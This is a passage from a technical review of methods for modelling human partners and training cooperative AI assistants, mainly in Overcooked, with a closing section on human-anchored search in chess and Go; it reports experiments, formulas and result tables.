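Laidlaw and Dragan keep the exponential formula but apply it to policies. In their Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD), the probability that a person follows policy π is

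p(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π)),

where J(π) is the policy's expected return. Good policies are more probable than bad ones, as before. But the person draws a policy once and keeps it, so a mistake that belongs to the policy will recur. As the assistant watches the person act, Bayes' rule raises the probability of every policy that made those actions likely.

A simplified version of the earlier example shows the effect. The person has a habit of taking one of the three actions, which they follow 90 percent of the time, and they take each of the other two 5 percent of the time. The three possible habits have initial probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. Before any observation, the predicted chance that the person will take the action worth 9 is 28 percent. It rises to 79 percent after they take it once and to 89 percent after they take it twice. The run of 20 identical choices now has a probability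 of about 3 percent.

A policy specifies action probabilities for every possible state, so a real task has too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution over policies with a neural network that receives the current state and a list of random numbers (1,000 in Overcooked). Each draw of the numbers produces one policy and stays fixed for the whole episode. Because the same numbers influence behavior in every state, a person's actions in one part of the kitchen can help predict their actions in another.

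Training minimizes the KL divergence between the network's distribution over policies and the true one. This is equivalent to maximizing β times the average return of the policies, plus the entropy of the distribution over policies. PPO maximizes the return. The entropy term measures how much the policies differ from one another, and each policy can still be consistent, whereas the entropy bonus in ordinary PPO makes a single policy behave more randomly.

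Calculating this entropy directly is impractical, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a second network, the discriminator, to estimate it. The discriminator receives ten states with the actions taken in them and classifies them as coming from the policy network or from a policy chosen without regard to reward. The policy network loses reward when the discriminator can tell the difference, which makes it less likely to keep producing the same few policies. The policies chosen without regard to reward come from a base distribution with an adjustable setting, α. Laidlaw and Dragan set α to 0.2, a low value that favors policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state.

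To predict a person's next action, they drew 50,000 policies, recorded a game with each, and trained a transformer (a neural network that reads sequences) to predict each action from everything that came before. The transformer learned to update its predictions without calculating probabilities for individual policies. A more explicit method, estimating the 1,000 hidden numbers for each player, was slower and predicted people's actions less well.

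Building a Boltzmann-rational partner requires the reward function but no human data. The model also assumes that people are fairly close to optimal, so it would not fit a player who has misunderstood the game.

### Predicting and partnering people in Overcooked

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the BPD on Carroll and colleagues' recordings from three kitchens: Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Each game lasted about three minutes, and each model predicted a player's next action from the game so far. The Boltzmann-rational model and a self-play agent did no better than random guessing. The BPD did nearly as well as a clone trained on other people's games in the same kitchen. In every kitchen, the researchers found a player who repeatedly made the same poor move in the same situation. The BPD came to predict that move, while the Boltzmann-rational model kept predicting a different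 one.

These scores depend heavily on how often people do nothing. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", so a model can get a good cross-entropy just by predicting that the player will stand still. Laidlaw and Dragan showed this with a predictor built from random policies that had no information about the reward. It seemed to rival both the clone and the BPD, but it predicted badly when they left out the "stay" actions. On the remaining actions, the Boltzmann model looked better than before but still did worse than the BPD and the clone. The BPD picked the correct action slightly less often than the clone.

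The researchers then trained assistants with PPO, using each human model as a training partner, and tested them with a human proxy. When training with the BPD, they drew a new partner policy from it for every episode. Assistants trained with the Boltzmann-rational partner tended to score poorly. Those trained with the BPD did better in all three kitchens and came close to those trained with a clone, although the clone-trained assistants did better in Forced Coordination. The results appear only as charts, and the experiment included no games with people.

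If the BPD helps because people have habits, an assistant that remembers its partner's earlier actions should do better than one that sees only the present. Laidlaw and Dragan trained both kinds and found little difference in performance. They suggest that assistants with memory may be harder to train.

The test may also have hidden the benefit of memory, because the proxy learned from many players at once. If half of them walked clockwise and half counterclockwise, the proxy would choose a direction at random each time it reached the same situation, and an assistant would have no personal habit to discover. Testing with real people, or with a separate clone of each player, would be a fairer test of the assistant's memory.

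So far, the BPD has succeeded most clearly at prediction. It also has an advantage as a training partner in these simulations, but this may come from the wide variety of competent partners it supplies rather than from anything the assistant infers about its partner during a game.

### Starting from good play and adding a little data

The BPD adapts to one person during one game. Yang and colleagues use the same assumption, that people are closer to optimal than to random, to get more from a small set of recordings. A new neural network starts with random settings and gives every action a similar probability, which amounts to a prior belief that people act at random. A clone that starts this way has to learn everything from the recordings, including that onions go in pots. Yang and colleagues instead started their improved clones as cooks already trained through self-play, which they call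 the optimal behavior prior (OBP). These clones only had to learn from the recordings how people differ from a good cook.

The self-play network trained in about 1.5 million different kitchens. Yang and colleagues then fitted it to 32,000 timesteps of play from 40 kitchens and tested it in five others, ranging from easy to hard. A clone trained on the same data from the usual random start never delivered a soup in the test kitchens. The clone that started from the self-play network did, and its scores were much closer to those of the player it was imitating. Fitting only the last layer, so that the data could change less of what the network had learned, improved the scores further, mainly in the harder kitchens.

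Yang and colleagues describe the prior as making human models "vastly more data-efficient", but they did not repeat the experiment with different amounts of data, so they have no figure for how much data it saves. They used 800 timesteps per kitchen, a thirtieth of the roughly 24,000 they say earlier researchers used to model people in a single kitchen. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier clones relied on hand-picked features and covered only one kitchen each. The experiment does show that, given the same recordings, a clone with the prior could finish the task and one without it could not.

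Cross-entropy did not reflect this difference. In the test kitchens, the clone without the prior never delivered a soup but scored 1.60, slightly better than the clone with the prior, which scored 1.70, or 1.61 with most layers fixed. The clone without the prior lowered its cross-entropy by predicting "wait" too often.

All the "human" play in this experiment was simulated. Yang and colleagues wanted to know exactly how their test partner behaved, so they wrote a program that always pursues the most efficient next subtask but stands still half the time. They based the amount of waiting on recordings of people, who waited in 40 to 65 percent of timesteps. Because the program is a good cook that pauses at random, a network that starts out as a good cook has little left to learn. The program doesn't habitually use the wrong pot or take the longer route, so the experiment cannot show how well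 OBP captures the consistent mistakes that motivated the BPD.

Yang and colleagues tried two other versions of the simulated person, which added Boltzmann errors to the choice of subtask and to individual movements. Preliminary results were similar, though these errors are also independent from one moment to the next. The version whose scores were closest to real people's was the worst at predicting their individual actions, with a cross-entropy of 3.19 against 1.62 for the simplest version.

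The OBP clones were better training partners in almost all of the test kitchens, though sometimes by small margins. Yang and colleagues observed that self-play agents often forced their partner to change course, while assistants trained with the clones stayed out of the way.

### Working out which of a few goals a person has

In Overcooked, the assistant already knows its partner's goal. Boltzmann rationality is more useful when the goal is hidden, because a planner can calculate what a sensible person would do for any goal, even one with no recorded behavior. In inverse planning, the assistant compares these predictions with what the person does and shifts its belief towards the goals that fit.

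*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces an assistant of this kind, CLIPS, that uses both a person's actions and their spoken requests. In one of its two test environments, a person wants one of four colored gems, some behind locked doors, and a robot can help by fetching keys and opening doors. The other is a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible goals, such as setting a table for three.

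For each goal, CLIPS computes a joint plan for the person and the robot. It assumes that the person takes actions from this plan with Boltzmann probabilities, and that any request mentions a few important steps of the plan. A language model estimates how likely someone describing those steps would be to use the person's exact words. If someone asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys, CLIPS can infer which one they mean from the gem they seem to be heading for.

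CLIPS assigns probabilities to 33 values of β between 1/8 and 32 and updates them as the person acts. If the person behaves erratically, lower values become more likely, and each action counts as weaker evidence about the goal. The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that are still possible. In one problem, two red doors fit the request, and CLIPS opened the one that led to both of the likely gems.

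To compare this with human judgment, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed 100 people 15 gem problems each. The participants watched what the person in the game did, read the request, and chose which gems the person might want and how the robot should help. Their average answers correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93 for the goal and 0.96 for the help. On average, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.74, and the participants gave it 0.67. The study shows that CLIPS's judgments in these situations are much like people's, but not how useful people would find it as a partner, because the participants never played with the robot or rated its help.

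The tests of helpfulness used a simulated person, who followed a good joint plan for the true goal unless the robot was plainly not cooperating. CLIPS reached the goal faster than the alternatives, whose plans were 26 to 68 percent longer in the gem environment. The simulated person behaved much like CLIPS's model of people, so the advantage would probably be smaller with real users.

The person's request was more informative about the true gem than their actions were. A version given only the actions assigned the true gem a probability of 0.31, barely above the 0.25 expected from random guessing, while a version given only the request assigned it 0.55. Both used the same noisily rational planner, since the request makes sense only as part of a plan. The actions became much more informative when the robot kept watching while it helped. The share of its helpful actions that were correct then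 rose from 43 to 88 percent, even without the request.

CLIPS inferred the wrong goal in one of the 30 gem problems, where the person's moves were inefficient for the gem they wanted. It then confidently gave the wrong help. Setting β to treat the person's choices as noisier would not necessarily have fixed this, because it makes all of their actions less informative without explaining the particular detour.

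Such failures are rarer when there are only a few goals and they call for clearly different actions. Suppose every action the person takes is three times as likely under the true goal as under any other. With four goals, three actions raise the probability of the true goal from 25 to 90 percent, so the model can be quite inaccurate and still identify it. With a million goals, reaching the same confidence takes 15 actions, and similar goals would share many of those actions. A person's habits also have little time to matter in short tasks.

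Small tasks also need less computation. CLIPS lists every combination of goal, plan and request that its model allows, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say becomes impractical when there are too many. Even in the household environment, the general planner was sometimes too slow or unreliable, so they replaced it with a formula written by hand for that environment. In a building task like Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft task, 20 positions that can each be filled or empty allow more than a million structures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose sampling the most plausible goals instead of listing them all. This would save computation, but the planner would still have to identify which goals are plausible.

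## Partners trained without human data in Overcooked

Cloned partners require recordings of people, and Boltzmann-rational partners require an assumption about how people make mistakes. Developers can avoid both requirements by training many artificial partners with different behavior. An assistant that has learned to work with all of them may also be able to work with a person, which would mean that varied practice matters more than an accurate human model.

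Carroll and colleagues doubted in 2019 that assistants trained without human data could work well with people, but the only population they tested contained three similar agents. Researchers have since trained assistants with larger or more varied populations, and people have scored well when playing with these assistants.

### Fictitious Co-Play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), in the five kitchens from the 2019 study. They first trained 32 self-play agents separately. The agents differed only in their networks' random starting weights, but that was enough for them to develop different private conventions.

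The researchers saved three copies of each agent, called checkpoints. The first was the untrained agent, which acts at random. The second was saved when the agent earned half its final reward, and the third at the end of training. This produced 96 partners, from beginners to experts, without extra training.

They then froze all 96 partners and trained the assistant with one randomly chosen partner at a time. The assistant's policy π_A learns to maximize the average of J(π_k, π_A) over the partners π_k, which makes it a best response to the whole population. The assistant has to adapt to its partners because they are frozen. Its network has a memory, so it can use a partner's earlier actions in a game to work out how to cooperate with that partner.

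FCP replaces human data collection with computation. Each partner agent trained for a billion timesteps, so the 32 partners needed 32 billion timesteps before the assistant could start training. The human recordings that Strouse and colleagues made for comparison contained 60,000 timesteps.

To find out which kind of variety mattered, the researchers removed the two earlier checkpoints from the population. In another version, they also varied the size of the partners' networks and whether they had a memory. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in 540 timesteps when the assistants played with new partners.

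| Test partner | All three checkpoints | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained partners, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the less skilled partners cut deliveries with the human proxy by more than half. Judging by a separate test that varied the number of self-play agents, a larger population could not have made up for this loss. An assistant trained with all three checkpoints of four agents delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy, compared with 4.7 for one trained with 32 experts. Adding agents beyond 32 made little difference. In these kitchens, variety in skill helped more than variety in the experts' conventions.

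### FCP and a clone-trained assistant with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with several kinds of agent in random order. They earned ten cents for every soup. After every second game, they reported which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

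People delivered more soups with FCP than with an assistant trained with a cloned partner (t = 7.8), an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together (t = 8.2), or a self-play agent (t = 12.3), with p < .001 for each comparison. The t value is the difference divided by its uncertainty. The clone-trained assistant did better than the self-play agent, as it had in 2019.

The participants' preferences were less clear. They preferred FCP to the clone-trained assistant, but the difference was barely significant (t = 2.0, p = .047), and in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination they sometimes preferred other agents. They also preferred the clone-trained assistant to the agent from the jointly trained population (p = .003), although they delivered about as many soups with each. Practice with a human-like partner may therefore make an assistant more pleasant to work with in ways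 the score doesn't measure.

This comparison may have put the clone at a greater disadvantage than the 2019 one did. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games of 1,200 timesteps in each kitchen and split them between the training partner and the proxy. Counting both players, each clone had about 6,000 examples per kitchen, compared with 18,000 in 2019. The researchers saw no noticeable difference in how well their clones performed. Yet their clone-trained assistant strongly favored one pot in kitchens with two, while the 2019 assistant had learned to use either. FCP used both pots almost equally, as people did.

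Resemblance to people may still matter, despite FCP's success. Strouse and colleagues noticed that people spent much of the game standing still, which self-play experts rarely do. A self-play agent therefore never learns to deal with slow partners, whereas an FCP agent trains with many of them because its partners include earlier checkpoints. These checkpoints aren't trained to imitate people, but they probably play more like an ordinary person than the experts do.

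Strouse and colleagues trained FCP without human recordings but used some to evaluate it. Before choosing which agents people would play with, they tested their agents with a proxy built from human recordings and with other artificial partners.

### Partners with preferences of their own

Every agent in an FCP population tries to score as many points as possible, including those that still play badly. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, show what happens when a person has a different goal. In Distant Tomato, a kitchen they designed, players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but tomatoes require more walking. All the self-play partners learned to make onion soup.

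An assistant trained with these partners has never played with one that uses tomatoes. If a person puts tomatoes in a pot, the assistant adds an onion and spoils the soup. Training with partners of different skill does not prepare the assistant for a person who uses tomatoes because they dislike onions.

An assistant that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule can identify a rare type of partner, but not a type missing from its training population. Suppose that one of 36 training partners prefers tomatoes, and that this partner is ten times as likely as the others to make each choice the assistant sees. The assistant should initially assign a 3 percent probability to playing with this partner. The probability rises to 22 percent after one such choice, 74 percent after two and 97 percent after three. If none of the 36 partners prefers tomatoes, the probability starts at zero and stays there. A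 population can therefore get the proportions of different types badly wrong and still be useful, provided it includes the right types and the assistant has time to tell them apart.

Yu and colleagues create partners with different preferences by giving each one a hidden reward. They list events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and assign each a random weight:

hidden reward = w₁ × event 1 + w₂ × event 2 + …

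In Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), Yu and colleagues train each biased partner to maximize its hidden reward while playing with a companion that tries to score points. Many sets of reward weights lead to nearly the same behavior, so they keep the partners that differ most in how often they cause each event. The assistant then trains with 36 partners, half biased and half trained to score points, and tries to score points with all of them.

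A biased partner repeats its odd choices because they increase its own reward, so it can represent consistent habits that random errors miss. Yu and colleagues prove that some hidden reward can account for any policy that does not adapt to its partner. This guarantee is weak by itself, because a reward that is always zero fits any policy. The method's success depends on whether the designers have listed the events that people care about, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge requires knowledge of the task.

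When Yu and colleagues tested HSP with the clones from the 2019 study, it had little advantage over other methods. It scored 300 in one position of Asymmetric Advantages, compared with 283 to 292 for FCP and two other population methods. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it did about as well as the best of them. Differences in implementation mattered more than the advantage of HSP. Yu and colleagues' own version of FCP scored 283 in a position where the best published result had been 141.

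The researchers attribute the small advantage to the clones, which covered only a narrow range of how people play. To test a wider range, they scripted partners with fixed habits and made sure that none behaved like the training partners. In the Distant Tomato layout, with a partner that only puts tomatoes in the pot, HSP scored 278, while the other methods scored between 16 and 23. HSP's advantage was smaller with most of the other scripted partners. The researchers chose the kind of habits that HSP is designed to handle, so these scores show what it can do but not how often people would need that ability.

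Sixty volunteers then played with the agents, with a separate group for each of five kitchens. They first played freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped, then played for the highest score. They clearly preferred HSP in free play. In Distant Tomato, when a pot already contained tomatoes, HSP correctly added more an average of 1.41 times per game, while the other assistants never did. When people made onion soup, HSP scored 340, almost as much as FCP's 344.

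In a second new kitchen, Many Orders, people scored 383 with HSP and 317 to 324 with the others, which tended to neglect the middle pot. In the three kitchens from 2019, HSP did better only in Counter Circuit, where it passed onions across the counter more readily. The benefit of varied preferences depended on how many ways there were to make soup in a kitchen, and two of the older kitchens may have been too simple to show it.

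### Drawing partners from a generative model

A population of 36 or 96 partners still leaves gaps between their strategies. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that fills these gaps with a model that can generate new partners. The model is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained to compress examples and reconstruct them. The first network turns a recorded game into a short list of numbers that represents the player's strategy. The second is a policy trained to reproduce the player's actions from those numbers.

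A KL penalty during training keeps the lists close to a simple random distribution. After training, a random draw from that distribution gives a usable partner that may not match any partner in the original population. Laidlaw and Dragan also produce policies from random numbers, but their partners learn from reward, while GAMMA's learn by imitating recorded games.

Liang and colleagues trained generative models on three existing populations, including one made with FCP. In each case, an assistant trained with the generated partners scored higher when paired with a cloned human proxy than one trained with the original population. The gains were largest in Counter Circuit and in another kitchen that allows many ways of cooperating.

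A generative model can also use a small amount of human data. A developer could run a few recorded human games through the first network, see which lists of numbers it produces, and generate training partners from similar lists. The partners' cooking skill would come mostly from the artificial population, and the recordings would only indicate which styles of play are common among people. This resembles Yang and colleagues' method of starting a clone from a self-play cook, except that it produces many partners instead of one.

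### Training in many kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested Carroll and colleagues' conjecture about self-play in many kitchens. Their agent, CEC, trains only with copies of itself, in new kitchens that a program keeps generating. CEC's success with people supports part of the conjecture.

Zhang and colleagues tested CEC in a simpler task, where two agents score only while they stand on the same one of two goals. CEC still did well when the goals were in new places, whereas ordinary self-play and FCP failed. But its score dropped when it played with an independently trained copy of itself. The rule "go to the same goal" works in every layout but doesn't specify which goal, so two agents can each learn a reliable way of choosing and still disagree, however many layouts they have practised in.

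Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the kitchens and the partners. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), starts with CEC agents trained separately in generated kitchens. A new assistant then trains in many kitchens with six of these agents, saved at early, middle and late stages as in FCP. Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination, but standard networks did not learn well from so much variety.

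To help the network cope, Zhang and colleagues also train it to predict the next state of the game. The network condenses everything it has seen in the episode into a set of numbers, z. From z and its own next action a, it then predicts the state that will follow. Training minimizes

−log p(next state | z, a).

The next state also depends on what the partner does, so predicting it well requires some knowledge of the partner. In agent-only tests, scores with independently trained partners were clearly lower without this extra prediction task. The finished assistant predicted people's movements better than chance, although it had never trained with human data.

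The numbers in z also contained information about the partner's skill. A simple classifier could use them to tell whether an artificial partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. In games with people, the classifier's results loosely matched how much Overcooked experience the players reported.

The assistant acted on this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, the top pot holds two onions, the right pot holds one, and the assistant is carrying another. With an expert partner, the assistant tends to use the nearer pot on the right, presumably leaving the partner to bring the last onion. With a beginner, it is more likely to fill the top pot itself so that at least one soup starts cooking. CECP has in effect learned a model of its partners, though Zhang and colleagues say that it represents general skill better than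 a particular partner's next actions.

### Seventy-three people in two kitchens

Zhang and colleagues compared CECP with five other agents, including FCP and CEC. They left the five standard kitchens out of CECP's training, while most of the other agents trained separately in each one. CECP still scored highest on average with human proxies in those kitchens. It also outscored CEC when paired with independently trained agents in 100 other kitchens that neither had seen.

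The researchers then recruited 73 people aged 19 to 72. Each person played one 200-timestep game with each agent, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Across the two kitchens, people scored significantly higher with CECP than with any other agent. They also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

CECP's advantage did not come from having the most varied partners. Zhang and colleagues took eight partners from each population-based method and measured how far they differed from their group's average choice of action in the same situation. The measure is zero when all eight make identical choices. It was 0.30 for CECP's partners, 0.31 for FCP's and 0.43 for those of the most varied method, which did worse with people than CECP did.

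The researchers point out that the two most similar partners in CECP's population still differed more than those in the other populations. But CECP's lead over FCP and the most varied method on this second measure was small. CECP's variety of kitchens and its prediction task more likely explain its success.

### Partners that avoid one place

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* introduces a way to get some of the benefit of many kitchens while staying in one. During training, the method picks a state from earlier games, such as a cook standing in a particular corner, and penalizes the partners for coming near it:

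new reward = game reward − α × 1/(distance to the blocked state + ε).

The setting α controls the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The penalty acts like an obstacle, so the partners have to find another way to make soup. Blocking a different state leads to different behavior.

Some states are essential, such as the one where a cook picks up a dish, so the method estimates how much blocking each state would reduce the partners' return and gradually learns not to block the ones that would reduce it most. The assistant trains partly with copies of itself and partly with partners that avoid a blocked state. It doesn't know which state its partner is avoiding, so it has to respond to what the partner does.

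The next table shows average scores when agents played with copies of themselves and with agents trained separately by the same method. E3T, in the third row, makes its training partners act randomly some of the time, here 30 percent.

| Training method | Counter Circuit, with itself | Counter Circuit, trained separately | Coordination Ring, with itself | Coordination Ring, trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
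| Self-play | 158 | 32 | 287 | 41 |
| FCP | 103 | 107 | 159 | 166 |
| E3T | 121 | 38 | 181 | 98 |
| GAMMA | 66 | 74 | 143 | 142 |
| CEC | 82 | 52 | 203 | 175 |
| State blocking | 246 | 168 | 333 | 316 |

In Counter Circuit, self-play agents lost four fifths of their score when paired with a separately trained agent. Adding random actions barely helped, since a partner that sometimes acts randomly still follows the same convention most of the time. State blocking led to much higher scores, even though its partners avoid places for reasons no person has. A partner can be useful for practice without resembling a person, as long as it pursues the task competently in an unfamiliar way.

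Some of the gap in the table may come from how the researchers trained the other methods. They trained FCP for 30 million timesteps, compared with a billion in Strouse and colleagues' experiment, and tuned the state-blocking settings separately for each kitchen. GAMMA also scored below FCP here, although Liang and colleagues had found that generated partners improved on an FCP population. The comparison here used other artificial agents as partners, while Liang and colleagues used a human proxy.

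The same pattern appeared with people. The 40 participants played 35 games each, one with each method in each kitchen, and did not know which method they were playing with. With state blocking, their average scores were highest in all five kitchens, they collided less often per soup delivered, and they agreed more strongly that they and the AI partner had coordinated well. Nobody has yet compared state blocking with CECP in games with people, so it is unclear which is better.

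### Does an assistant still need human data?

These experiments show that an assistant can work well with people in Overcooked without training on human recordings. They are much weaker evidence that human recordings would not help. Only Strouse and colleagues asked people to play with both a population-trained assistant and a clone-trained one, and their clones learned from little data. The human studies of HSP, CECP and state blocking did not include clone-trained assistants. None of them tested the improved clones that Yang and colleagues made by starting from a self-play cook, so no study with people has compared the best assistants of each kind.

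The successful populations are also built on assumptions about people, in FCP that they differ in skill and in HSP that they care about certain events in the game. Designers chose these kinds of variety because they already knew something about human players. In an unfamiliar task, they might not know which differences matter, but they could learn this from a few recordings of people doing it. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining FCP's variety with the human-like play of clones.

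Short games limit what the human studies can show about adaptation. Most games lasted about a minute, and Zhang and colleagues' participants played only once with each method. Games this short can show whether an assistant gets in the way at first, but not whether a pair develops shared habits over an afternoon. Training with frozen partners, like the 2019 clone, cannot prepare an assistant to develop such habits.

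CECP can play in kitchens it has never seen, but people tested it in only two, both standard layouts that researchers have studied since 2019. Its results in the 100 generated kitchens came from games between artificial agents.

Training with varied partners may not be enough when an assistant works with more than one person. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that larger teams can divide the work in too many ways for a population of training partners to cover, and that an assistant trained with the whole population may settle for a safe but rigid strategy. Their method also rewards the assistant for moving the team towards patterns of cooperation that have scored well before. They tested it with 30 people, in teams of two people and one machine, and report better team performance than with competing methods.

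All of these assistants were also given the measure of success. Even HSP, which trains with partners who have hidden preferences, rewards the assistant only for points. The assistant learns to help someone make tomato soup because the soup earns points. If a person wanted to line up onions along the counter, the assistant would get no reward for helping and would learn at most to work around that person. When the person's goal is hidden, training with artificial partners that have invented habits could also lead the assistant to infer the wrong goals from people's actions.

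## Search anchored to human play in chess, Go and Diplomacy

Artificial partners can be very skilled, but their training doesn't make them act like people. Clones choose moves that people would choose, but often play worse over a whole game than the people they copied. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tried to build a human model with the strengths of both. They let a clone plan ahead, but penalized the plan for departing from what the clone would have done without planning. A clone used this way is called the anchor policy.

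Chess and Go are competitive games, so these experiments test the human model rather than an assistant. The experiments are useful because millions of recorded human games let researchers measure small differences in how well a model predicts human moves.

### Clones too weak, self-play too strange

The chess clones came from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020). The paper's model, Maia, is a set of neural networks that each predict the moves of players at one skill level. Skill is measured by Elo rating, which runs from roughly 500 for weak players to 3,000 for the strongest. Maia1900, for example, learned from about 10 million online games between players rated 1900 to 1999.

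Maia1900 predicts the moves of the human players it imitates well, but it is hundreds of rating points weaker than them. It comes close to their level only in the fastest games, where people have little time to plan. In Go, models trained to imitate top players' games have reached only a middling expert level on public servers.

The weakest Maia models, by contrast, seem to play better than the people they imitate if they mostly choose their most probable move. Each weak player makes different mistakes, and a model of the average player leaves out many of those mistakes.

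Programs that learn through self-play are far stronger than programs trained to imitate people, but they choose human moves less often. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo, a self-play Go program, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level. The three versions matched about 35 to 43 percent of human moves, while a model trained to imitate human play matched 57.8 percent.

### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

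Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) improves on a first guess about the best move by exploring what might follow. It needs a prior, τ(s, a), which gives the probability of each move a in position s, and a value function, V(s), which estimates the final result from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In these experiments, both came from networks trained on human games.

The search starts with a tree that contains only the current position, and each iteration adds one position to it:

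1. Starting from the current position, the search follows moves down the tree, using the selection rule below at each position.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
3. The value function estimates the result from there.
4. The search updates the average value, Q, and the visit count, N, of every move on the path.

The selection rule picks the move with the highest

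Q(s, a) + c × τ(s, a) × √(total visits) / (N(s, a) + 1).

Q is the average result so far, from the point of view of the player to move. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior probability and few visits in the search so far. The constant c scales the bonus.

Suppose c is 2 and the search has made 49 visits to the moves in a position. It has tried move A 34 times, with an average value of 0.10, and the prior gives A a probability of 0.6. A's score is 0.10 + 2 × 0.6 × 7/35 = 0.34. Move B has a prior probability of 0.1, but the search has tried it 6 times, with an average value of 0.20. B's score is 0.20 + 2 × 0.1 × 7/7 = 0.40, so the search tries B next. If B keeps doing well, the search will visit it more often than it would have based on the prior alone.

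When the search ends, the probability of each move is its share of the visits. A very large c makes these shares nearly equal to the prior, and a c close to zero makes the search concentrate on the move with the highest estimated value.

### Why the prior acts as an anchor

The designers of AlphaZero, the program that made this form of search famous, chose the selection rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. The visit shares come close to the policy π that maximizes

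average Q − λ × KL(τ‖π), with λ = c√N / (number of moves + N),

where N is now the total number of visits. The search therefore looks for good moves while paying a penalty for leaving the prior. AlphaZero's prior comes from self-play, so the penalty only guides the search. If the prior comes from people, the same penalty keeps the search close to human play.

Jacob and colleagues state this result with a plus sign before λ and describe λ as proportional to c√N. Both appear to be misprints. A plus sign would reward the search for leaving the prior, and a weight that grew with N would keep longer searches closer to the prior. Grill and colleagues subtract the penalty and show that its weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Jacob and colleagues also use c/√N in an appendix. With c = 2, the weight is 0.29 after 49 visits and 0.029 after 4,900. Developers who give the search more time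 will therefore get a less human-like model unless they also increase c.

### The anchored policy in one formula

The penalty can also use the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(π‖τ), which gives a simpler formula. The task is to find the policy that maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot increase the total. The derivative with respect to π(a), which is Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ, must therefore be the same for every action. This means that log(π(a)/τ(a)) equals Q(a)/λ plus a constant, so

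π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

The anchored policy multiplies the probability that people would choose each action by a factor that grows with the action's value. If the anchor gives all actions equal probability, the policy is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1/λ.

Suppose people choose three actions with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the actions are worth 0, 1 and 1.2. The next table shows the anchored policy for several values of λ.

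| λ | Action worth 0 | Action worth 1 | Action worth 1.2 | Average value | KL divergence from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 1.03 | 1.08 |

At λ = 0.25, the policy almost never chooses the worst action, but it still chooses the second-best action more often than the best because people choose it five times as often. A Boltzmann-rational model with a positive β would always give the best action the highest probability. Without the anchor, the same λ would give the best action a probability of 0.69. With the anchor, the best action becomes the most likely only when λ falls below about 0.12. An anchored model can therefore reproduce a mistake that most people make, provided the mistake doesn't reduce the payoff too much.

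Tree search uses KL(τ‖π), which gives the solution λτ(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, the two formulas nearly agree at λ = 4, but at λ = 0.25 the tree-search formula gives 0.14, 0.28 and 0.57. The KL(τ‖π) penalty is heaviest for abandoning moves people usually play and light for adopting moves they rarely play. Tree search therefore keeps more probability on the common bad action and also shifts probability faster to the rare good one.

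Researchers still use both directions of the KL divergence. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes KL(π‖τ) as the conventional choice for keeping a policy π near a fixed reference τ. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one.

### Better predictions and much stronger play

For chess, Jacob and colleagues added search to three of the original Maia networks without retraining them. They left out the opening moves and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. For Go, they trained a network to imitate human moves on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on 6,500 from 2015 and 2016. The search ran for 50 iterations per move.

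The first four rows of the table give the percentage of human moves that each model predicted correctly. The last two give the percentage of games that the model with search won against the same model without it, counting a draw as half a win.

| | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia1100, moves predicted | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
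| Maia1500, moves predicted | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Maia1900, moves predicted | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
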